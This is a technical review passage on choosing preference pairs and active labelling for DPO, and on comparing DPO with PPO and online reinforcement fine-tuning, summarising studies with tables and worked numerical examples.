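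### How results improve with more pairs

In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of 67,248 preference pairs. They did this three times with different random samples, producing 15 models. They then compared each model with the original on MT-Bench and scored it as its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. The score peaked at 19.1 points and averaged 15.4.

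More data generally helped, but the average score dipped at 60% of the data before recovering, and one of the three series showed a noticeably different pattern. Bernardelle and Demartini conclude that the choice of training pairs matters. Chance may also explain much of the variation, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each in two parts. If 60% of the 160 comparisons have a winner, the margin of error on one model's score is about 12 points.

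The pairs came from three datasets, and variety seemed to matter as much as quantity. Training on the smallest dataset, with about 6,000 pairs from conversations, gave a peak score of 7.5, and training on the largest, with about 51,000 pairs, gave 8.3. Only training on the combined data reached 19.1. The smallest subset of the combined data tested had over 13,000 pairs, so the curve doesn't show what happens with a few hundred.

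The shape of the curve also depends on what researchers measure. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained models on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human choices between chatbot replies. The models' accuracy at predicting new human choices levelled off at around half the data, but the win rate of their replies kept rising. A developer who tracked only accuracy might stop collecting labels too early.

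### Training on a tenth of a labelled dataset

In some studies from 2025, training on only 10% of a dataset's pairs matched or beat training on all of them, but the studies' criteria for choosing that 10% conflict.

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly better. They argue that labelling errors make a model underestimate the differences between answers. Suppose people prefer one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If one label in five is flipped at random, only 74% of the labels favour that answer, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.05. Errors are less likely when the difference is obvious, so training on those pairs counteracts the shrinkage.

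Their method, BeeS, measures each pair's reward margin, the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, in two ways. An existing reward model supplies one margin. The other is the implicit reward margin of a small model that has had DPO training on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS converts each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, and combines the two:

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

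Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to give 0.94, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a low margin from either source lowers the pair's rank.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. They regard these as the hardest pairs, and point out that the σ factor in the DPO gradient is larger for them. However, they measure the gap with a separate selector model, and in the model about to be trained, every pair starts with the same factor.

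Both studies tested 8-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are win rates corrected for answer length, in per cent:

| Study and dataset | Before DPO | Random tenth | Selected tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback, base model | 9.6 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback, instruction-tuned model | 22.9 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
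| Qi and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 2.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Qi and colleagues, SHP | 2.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Qi and colleagues, Skywork | 2.6 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a random tenth of each dataset did almost as well as the selected tenth. The random tenth recovered at least 92% of the gain from the full dataset, and on Skywork it did better than the full dataset. So most of the saving came from the datasets being larger than necessary.

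Selection made a much larger difference in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. They trained for two epochs regardless of the number of pairs, so a tenth of the data presumably also meant a tenth of the updates. The model trained on a random tenth may simply have had too few updates. Pairs with large margins reduced the loss fastest, which would be an advantage in a short run.

The two selection rules also conflict. Qi and colleagues rank pairs from the lowest gap, so pairs with a negative gap, where the selector model favours the rejected answer, come first. Deng and colleagues found such pairs harmful. A model trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins won 37% of its comparisons, against 83% for a model trained on 2,000 random pairs. Differences between the selector models may explain part of the conflict. Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter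 model that had already been through preference training, while Deng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset.

### The gap or the chosen answer?

A pair often has a large margin because its chosen answer is excellent, so a rule that selects large margins also tends to select good chosen answers. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects by building datasets from answers that a reward model had already scored. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the margin about the same raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen answers and widening the margin with worse rejected answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

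The rejected answer still has to differ enough from the chosen one for the model to learn from the pair. On UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues got a win rate of 36.5% by pairing the best answers with the worst. The win rate fell to 33.6% when they paired the best with the second-best, and to 25.8% when they paired low-quality chosen answers with the worst.

### Why selecting labelled pairs doesn't save labels

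The implicit reward gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, so a program can calculate it only after someone has chosen between the two answers. Qi and colleagues needed labels for all 385,000 pairs in SHP, a dataset of human preferences, to select a tenth of them. Selecting pairs this way reduces training time but not the number of choices people have to make.

Before a person labels a pair, a program can calculate the size of the predicted gap between the two answers, but can only estimate which one the person will choose. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with large positive margins and pairs with large negative margins have opposite effects on the policy, even though the loss falls equally quickly on both.

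Filtering with a general reward model can remove noise from a dataset of average preferences, but with personal feedback it could remove the labels that distinguish the user. For example, if a user likes very short answers and the reward model favours longer ones, the user's most distinctive choices will have negative margins, and BeeS would treat them as probable mistakes.

### What makes a question informative

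Active learning selects which comparisons people are asked to label. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an early version for DPO called APL. It first picks the prompts for which the model is most uncertain what to write, then picks the pairs of responses for which the implicit reward confidently predicts a preference. If the person disagrees with a confident prediction, the label corrects a large error. A later method, divAPO, combines the two stages.

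Many newer methods look for pairs where the reward model lacks information. One way to find them is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree on answers similar to those people have already judged, and to differ elsewhere. Suppose four reward models predict the probability that a user will prefer the first answer in each of two pairs:

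| Pair | Four predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar friendly replies | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A joke and a formal apology | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so a single reward model couldn't distinguish between them. For the similar replies, all four models predict an even split, so another vote would change their predictions little. For the joke and the apology, each model makes a definite prediction, so about half must be wrong, and one answer from the user would show which ones.

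### Thompson sampling in SEA

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish between collecting comparisons from customers and collecting them from paid annotators. Customers need a useful reply, so the company wants both answers it shows them to be good. It can show paid annotators a bad answer if the comparison is informative.

Their method, SEA, uses Thompson sampling, a technique from 1933 for balancing the search for better options against the use of options that already work. SEA has an ensemble of small reward networks that share one frozen language model. It then proceeds as follows:

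1. Sample a set of candidate answers from the current policy.
2. Pick one reward network at random, and take the candidate it scores highest.
3. For customers, repeat step 2 with newly picked networks until a different answer comes up. For annotators, take the candidate for which the networks' predictions against the first answer vary most.
4. Ask which of the two answers is better, and update the reward networks and the policy.

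At first the networks' scores differ widely, so picking a network at random leads to a variety of answers. As labels accumulate, the scores converge and the same good answers appear more often.

The researchers trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model as the annotator. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many choices as online DPO with randomly sampled answers to reach the same win rate. The rule for customers produced the best answers during training, and the rule for annotators produced the best final model. Choosing the pair with the greatest uncertainty, regardless of quality, was worse than the best rule on each measure.

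SEA needed fewer human labels partly because it chose better comparisons to ask for. It also trains the policy on pairs that its own reward networks have labelled, which improved results further without more human labels.

### The gradient rule in ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, select pairs without a separate reward model. For each candidate pair, they calculate the gradients of the two answers' implicit rewards and subtract one from the other. The result, g, shows how a label on that pair would push the model's weights. They choose the pair with the highest value of

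√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where V adds up the products g gᵀ for all the pairs people have already labelled. The formula gives a low score to pairs whose effect on the weights would resemble that of earlier ones. For example, suppose g has only two entries, and earlier labels have contributed 100 to V in the first direction and 4 in the second. A pair with g = (1, 0) scores √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with g = (0, 1) scores √(1/4) = 0.5. The second pair is more worth asking about because few labels so far concern that direction.

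In practice, g has far too many entries to store for every pair. Lin and colleagues calculate it only for the weights of an adapter, then compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the relationships between pairs. They also scale every g to the same magnitude so that longer or shorter answers gain no advantage.

In each round, ActiveDPO started with 3,000 candidate pairs and requested labels for 50. With Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen3 models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, it achieved higher average rewards than random selection for the same number of labels. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many labels this advantage would save. A reward model supplied the preference labels and also scored the final answers.

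They also found that the best pairs depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different data, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the second copy its highest win rate and the first copy its lowest. This is a reason to be cautious about using one model to select data for another, as Qi and colleagues do.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. Their method asks about one pair of answers per prompt and updates the model after every 64 choices:

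1. Sample 16 answers to each of 64 prompts from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, predict the choice with 100 different reward heads, small networks attached to the main reward model.
3. Ask about the pair for which the 100 predicted probabilities have the highest variance.
4. Update the reward model and the heads with the 64 choices.
5. Train the policy on the pairs from step 3, and on the answers to each prompt that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest.
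6. Sample 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts, and train the policy on those with the highest and lowest scores. Nobody judges these answers.

Each reward head has one part with fixed random weights and another that learns from the choices. The program adds both outputs to the main reward. The random parts give the heads different predictions, and these differences shrink only where the trained parts have enough data to correct them. The 100 heads together add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

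One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where choosing one would decide how the comment should be classified.

To train the policy on an answer Y and its alternative Y′, the method multiplies the gradient of Y's log-probability by

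P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε.

It then does the same for Y′. The constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, is a small positive number. If the predicted preference for Y is 70%, the signals for Y and Y′ are +0.2 and −0.2 without ε, and +0.22 and −0.18 with an ε of 0.02. The combined effect of adding ε is a slight push towards making the sampled answers more probable.

Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then performance collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The method also has a KL penalty, which penalises drift from a moving average of the policy's own weights instead of from a frozen reference model.

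Offline RLHF collects choices only between the starting model's answers. The full method matched its win rate with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. If each choice takes half a minute, this would save about 1,500 hours of human work, but the full method generates about 640,000 answers while collecting 20,000 choices.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking better questions, because the full method also uses fresh answers, the nudge and the extra prompts. Asghari and colleagues tested an online version that asked about two of the 16 answers, chosen at random. It did much better than offline RLHF, and selecting the pairs by variance improved the results further.

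They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, as online DPO does. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. A reward model can score all 16 answers and the answers to unlabelled prompts, whereas direct training uses only the two answers in each question.

The same simulator made all of these choices and judged the final win rates. The projected thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to each method's win rate w after n choices:

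w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)⁻ᵇ.

The constant b determines how quickly the share of lost comparisons falls as choices accumulate. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. The saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold if the true ratio were 1.8, and about 3,500-fold if it were 2.5. The projection also assumes that the curve for offline RLHF holds up to a billion choices, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

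### When random questions do as well

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs of answers on the same prompts. Thirty open models wrote candidate answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and a language model judged them. The researchers then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

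| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Thompson sampling, two promising answers | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Thompson sampling, one promising and one poor answer | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
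| A large model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that, for DPO, the two standard approaches, uncertainty and ordinary Thompson sampling, did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ordinary Thompson sampling often paired two strong answers, which gave the policy little contrast to learn from. The two rules that favoured pairs with a large gap between the answers did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000.

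A comparison that is informative for the reward model can be a poor training pair for the policy. If the reward model is already 95% confident about which response the user will prefer, the user's choice conveys only 0.29 bits on average, compared with one bit when both choices are equally likely. Yet that pair may give the policy a clearer training signal. Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by asking about uncertain pairs but also training the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Active methods for DPO usually have to train on the same pairs they ask about.

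The last row of the table is the delta-learning approach used for Olmo 3, which needed no judgements. Its success with DPO suggests that these benchmarks mostly measure general quality, which a model's size predicts well. Size doesn't predict whether a particular user prefers blunt replies, so we can't infer much from these results about how many labels it takes to learn a personal preference. The candidates also came from 30 models of very different ability, and a developer who samples from a single policy will find fewer large gaps between candidates.

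Other recent comparisons with random selection are also discouraging:

- *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a method based on APL in online DPO with modern models, and reports the result in its title. With a strong model, random answers from the current policy may already be varied and relevant enough.
- In the SEA experiments, APL needed far fewer labels than random selection with a 1-billion-parameter model, but almost none of this advantage remained at 6.9 billion.
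- In the ActiveDPO experiments, APL did worse than random selection on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to perform alike on larger models and on very noisy data. In one of their own tests, ActiveDPO finished about level with the other methods.
- Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting which samples the expert should review.

Choosing which comparisons to ask for is more likely to help when there is little to learn. PReF, which describes a user with a few weights, needed only 15 well-chosen questions instead of more than 40, because each answer could rule out a large share of the possible weights. A whole policy can change in far more ways, and the effect of a single label is much harder to predict.

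A selection rule can't help if none of the candidates has what the user wants. Pan and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the comparisons. This fits the DITTO test, in which training on four emails worked better than training on 500 choices.

### Letting the model label its own answers

Semi-supervised training combines a limited number of human labels with labels that a model produces itself. SEA and the method of Asghari and colleagues both do this with separate reward networks. Ultra-DPO uses the policy's implicit reward instead. Each update has four steps:

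1. Take a prompt with a human-labelled pair and calculate the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Sample several new answers to the same prompt from the current policy.
3. Calculate each new answer's implicit reward, β₁ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and subtract the average to get its advantage.
4. Update the policy on both the human-labelled pair and the new answers, giving the new answers a smaller weight λ. A penalty with its own setting, β₂, limits how far the new answers move the policy.

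The human labels therefore apply to new answers but not to new prompts. In principle, the implicit reward could also score answers to unlabelled prompts, as the reward model of Asghari and colleagues does.

For a new answer, the implicit reward and the penalty both depend on the same log-ratio, so together they change the weights in the direction

λ(β₁ − β₂) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] · ∇ log π(y|x).

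He et al. got the best results with β₁ larger than β₂, which makes the update strengthen changes the policy has already made, including mistakes. If the human labels have doubled the probability of a friendly reply and halved that of a blunt one, the log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, and training pushes both further from zero.

On HH-RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and GPT-5.2 as judge, Ultra-DPO won 87.8% of comparisons with the starting model. DPO won 84.3%, and the best of the other methods, a form of reinforcement learning, won 84.6%. Ultra-DPO trained on half of the human labels, about 85,000, also beat DPO, IPO and SimPO trained on all of them. Adding the self-labelling step raised IPO's win rate by 1.9 percentage points and SimPO's by 2.9.

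The penalty needs careful tuning, because when β₂ was close to zero, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model and its win rate fell. He and colleagues also caution that self-labelling can't fully make up for human data that is too sparse or unrepresentative. The smallest share of HH-RLHF they tested still contained about 17,000 choices.

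## Direct preference optimisation compared with reinforcement fine-tuning

DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning can produce different policies from the same preference pairs. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually fits a separate reward model, trains on fresh answers from the current policy, and uses a different loss. Many published comparisons change all three at once, so they can't show which difference matters. Reinforcement fine-tuning performs better in most of them, sometimes by a small margin, but it takes more computing and more careful tuning.

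### When both methods have the same optimum

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that direct preference optimisation and reinforcement fine-tuning produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The reward model must be able to express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, the policy must be able to represent the result, and training must find the true optimum. The proof holds for any number of preference pairs, because both methods fit the same rewards to the users' choices, and the new answers sampled during reinforcement learning add no information about the users.

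The two methods can still have different optima, because a policy that favours an answer nobody has compared can have the lowest possible DPO loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning rules this policy out if the reference model gives that answer no probability. If the reference model gave it even a tiny probability, though, a reward model could also score the answer far too high.

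The KL penalty may still give reinforcement learning an advantage in practice, because it applies to new answers the policy generates, whereas DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, kept the probability of such answers low.

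### When a model cannot represent the truth

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited to represent the truth. They assume unlimited preference pairs and perfect training.

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The reference model gives equal probability to a reply with no date (reward 0), one with the right date (reward 4) and one with the wrong date (reward −1). At β = 1, the best policy gives the right date 98% of the time. Both methods find this policy if nothing limits them.

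Now suppose the policy is too small to tell the two dates apart, so it has to give them equal probability. Reinforcement learning uses the correct rewards, which average 1.5 for a reply with a date, so the policy settles on probabilities of 45% for each date and 10% for no date.

DPO instead fits people's choices. People prefer the right date to no date 98% of the time, and the wrong date to no date 27% of the time, which averages 63%. A reward gap of only 0.51 between a date and no date would produce the same average, so DPO stops when the model gives each date a probability of 38% and no date 23%. This average understates the benefit of the right date, which is far better than no date, because a preference rate can't exceed 100%.

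The reward model that can't distinguish the dates gives both a reward of 0.51, so reinforcement learning with it produces the same 38% policy. DPO doesn't use that reward model, so it reaches 98% for the right date.

The table shows the RLHF objective for this example, calculated with the true rewards, next to the general result that Shi and colleagues prove.

| What can represent the truth | Reinforcement learning | DPO | General result |
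|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and policy | 2.93 | 2.93 | Equal |
| Reward model only | 1.20 | 1.13 | Reinforcement learning is at least as good |
| Policy only | 1.13 | 2.93 | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither, with the same limits | 1.13 | 1.13 | Equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | – | – | Either can win |

Online DPO doesn't always make up for a limited policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where it does no better than plain DPO and worse than reinforcement learning, even with a carefully designed way of sampling answers. Online DPO can help when the reward model and the policy have the same limits, because its comparisons concentrate on the answers the policy gives.

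### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished reply, while a policy has to choose each token before the reply is finished, which requires estimating how good each possible opening is.

In the parcel example, the value of the opening "Your parcel will arrive on" depends on both the rewards and how often the reference model would continue with the right date. If it would give the right and wrong dates equally often, the value is log[(e⁴ + e⁻¹)/2], or 3.3. If it would give the right date only 10% of the time, the value is 1.8, so the policy has to learn a different number even though the rewards are the same.

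DPO can need more comparisons than training a reward model does. Suppose a program describes each answer with d features, such as length and formality, but only k of them affect people's choices. Reward model training can take advantage of the fact that most features don't matter. DPO also has to learn the value of an answer's opening, which may depend on all d features even when the reward depends on only k.

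For a task with answers of two tokens, Shi and colleagues prove that, after n comparisons, the average squared error in the reward gaps is

- at least of order d/n for DPO, and
- at most of order k · log d / n for a reward model that looks for the best set of k features.

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, DPO's figure is 1,000/n and the reward model's is about 69/n, so DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

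Shi and colleagues constructed this case to show that such a gap is possible. The theorem applies to two-token answers with a specially chosen vocabulary, and doesn't directly extend to longer answers. The advantage is also larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the advantage to a factor of between 2 and 3.5.

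The reward model's better rate also requires an impractical search, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the feature weights, but its guaranteed error is only of order √(k · log d / n). This is lower than d/n for fewer than about 14,500 comparisons. But the proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only when n is at least of order d², which is a million comparisons here. With that many, the practical method's guarantee is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that a practical reward model beats DPO.

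A million comparisons is also far more than one user could make. Real models have even more features. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model represents a prompt and answer with 4,096 numbers, so d² is about 17 million.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, running each experiment three times. A separate model that scores harmlessness supplied the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. Reinforcement learning did better with the weak policy and an accurate reward, while online DPO did better with the weak reward model and an unfrozen policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, probably because this reward model was especially limited.

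They also trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. With fewer pairs, the separate reward model ranked answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. This supports the idea that a reward is easier to learn, even though the theorem doesn't cover such small datasets. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used a regression loss instead of PPO, so the results provide little evidence about PPO's stability.

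### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on conversation, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers between rounds and a reward model labels them. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the first three tests and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on the last.

| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
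|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness relative to a published safe model | −2.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| Interview-level programming problems solved within five attempts | 10.1% | – | 9.3% | 18.0% |

With GPT-4 as judge, PPO's conversational answers won 42% of comparisons with DPO's and lost 30%. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%, so training on new answers closed part of the gap. On the safety data, both versions of DPO made the model safer but slightly less helpful, while PPO made it both safer and more helpful.

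The programming results are less relevant to user feedback because the reward came from running each program on test cases, which is far more reliable than a reward model trained on people's choices. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, neither PPO nor iterative DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning.

A larger study found a smaller difference. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, up to about 61,000 per dataset. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill. The starting model scored 56.8.

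| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It did better at programming (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of data mattered much more. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 different datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Someone with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from better feedback than from switching to PPO.

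Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's overall average by only a further 0.6 points, although its score on school mathematics rose from 53 to 58.

### Offline and online training with the same loss

These comparisons can't explain PPO's advantage over DPO because the two methods differ in so many ways. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed one difference by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline version trained on stored pairs of answers, while the online version trained on the policy's current answers, using labels from a preference model trained on the same stored pairs.

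Tang and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. At the same distance, online training generally gave better answers than offline training on all four datasets, and its best results were also better. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The offline version had an advantage in tuning, since they tried various settings for it but used a single set for the online version.

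They then tested several explanations. Neither the wider variety of online answers nor the quality of the stored answers convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline policies were better than online ones at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing answers.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 with the DPO loss. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and trained the policy and the reward model from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With the same number of updates, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points when they used all the preference pairs, and by about the same margin when they used smaller fractions of them.

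Swamy and colleagues also used the reward model to improve a policy already trained offline on the same pairs. A round of online DPO raised the policy's win rate further without any new human labels.

Reinforcement learning had a much smaller advantage in the 2026 experiments by He and colleagues, where the best such method beat DPO by 0.3 percentage points when both were trained on the same human choices. The advantage therefore varies widely between studies, all of which used far more than the 50 or 100 choices that one person might make.

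### Separating the reward model, the samples and the loss

The comparisons are easier to interpret when grouped by what differs between the two sides.

| Comparison | Reward model | Fresh answers | Loss | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO (Xu and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues) | PPO only | PPO only | Different | PPO |
| Offline and online training (Tang and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues) | Online only | Online only | Same | Online |
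| Offline and online DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Both | Online only | Same | Online, by 23 to 30 points |
| Online training with and without a reward model (Asghari and colleagues) | One side only | Both | Different | With a reward model |
| Iterative DPO and PPO (Xu and colleagues) | Both | Both | Different | PPO, narrowly in conversation |

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fresh answers help, because their comparison varied nothing else. The evidence that a separate reward model helps is also good, though in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues the reward model let the policy learn from many more answers as well.

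The effect of the loss is the least certain. PPO generates new answers at every update, while iterative DPO generates them only between rounds, so part of PPO's lead over iterative DPO may come from fresher answers rather than from its loss.

### How reinforcement learning can help without new information

Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement fine-tuning to judging an answer being easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that good routes reach the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy needs to learn which way to turn at every junction. A few comparisons between routes might be enough to teach the rule, but not all the turns. Reinforcement learning can then find the turns by trying routes and scoring them with the rule.

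On this view, training a reward model first narrows the search. DPO searches over every policy that fits the pairs, including ones that are best only under a very complicated reward, while reinforcement learning searches only over policies that are best under a fairly simple reward. The narrower search helps if people's preferences are simple. The sparse-reward result from Shi and colleagues is a mathematical example of this idea.

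Several experiments support this explanation for summaries:

- A separate reward model predicted people's choices on new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same model and used the same data.
- A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, so judging summaries seems to be a fairly simple task.
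- For two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, online training improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point.
- When the score was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training brought no improvement. To judge answers by this score, a model has to know the reference text, and a model that knows the text could simply write it.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the extra answers simply make training easier. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate barely changed. The explanation has held up in more tests than the alternatives, though most of the evidence comes from one task and one family of small models. The two special cases may also have other causes; a two-word summary, for example, leaves little room for any method to improve it.

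If the explanation is right, the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what the user wants. Short answers are easy to recognise and easy to write, so DPO should do nearly as well for a user who prefers them. If the user wants reports whose sections build on one another, a reward model should help more, because such reports are much easier to judge than to write. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between the two methods to grow for long tasks that require planning, such as those given to AI agents, but they didn't test this.

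### When stored answers work better

Training a model on its own new answers doesn't always help. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds. Each round used either stored answers from a public dataset or new answers from the model itself, and the same preference model labelled both. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length.

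| Training | Llama 3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored again | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, fresh answers improved Llama 3 three times as much as stored ones did, but improved Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 worse. Zephyr benefited greatly from fresh answers once it had trained on stored ones. Llama 3 did best with fresh answers in both rounds, reaching 44.5%.

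Sun and colleagues suggest that training has two stages. A model that rarely gives good answers first needs varied examples from elsewhere, because comparing two of its own poor answers teaches it little. Once it often gives good answers, it learns more from comparing its own. Llama 3 had already been through preference training, whereas this version of Zephyr had been through only supervised fine-tuning. The two stages may also help explain why Olmo 3 benefited from other models' answers in its DPO stage, which came straight after supervised fine-tuning.

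Changing how new answers are sampled can also reduce the number of labels needed. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) draws some pairs of answers from two altered versions of the policy, one that exaggerates the changes training has made since the reference model and one that partly reverses them. The annotator's choice between the two answers shows whether training is heading in the right direction. In iterative DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a reward model as the annotator, this method cut labelling and computing by over 40%.

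The saving may not apply to every setup. Shi and colleagues considered this method so similar to ordinary sampling at β = 0.1 that they used ordinary sampling in their experiments.

### Computing, tuning and forgetting

PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model estimates the eventual reward of a partly written answer. If each has 8 billion parameters and stores each weight in 2 bytes, the weights alone take 64 gigabytes. DPO needs 32 gigabytes for the policy and the reference model, or 16 if the program stores the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. GRPO needs no value model.

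Training also takes more memory than storing the weights, and PPO trains the value model as well as the policy. Adapters reduce the memory that both methods need.

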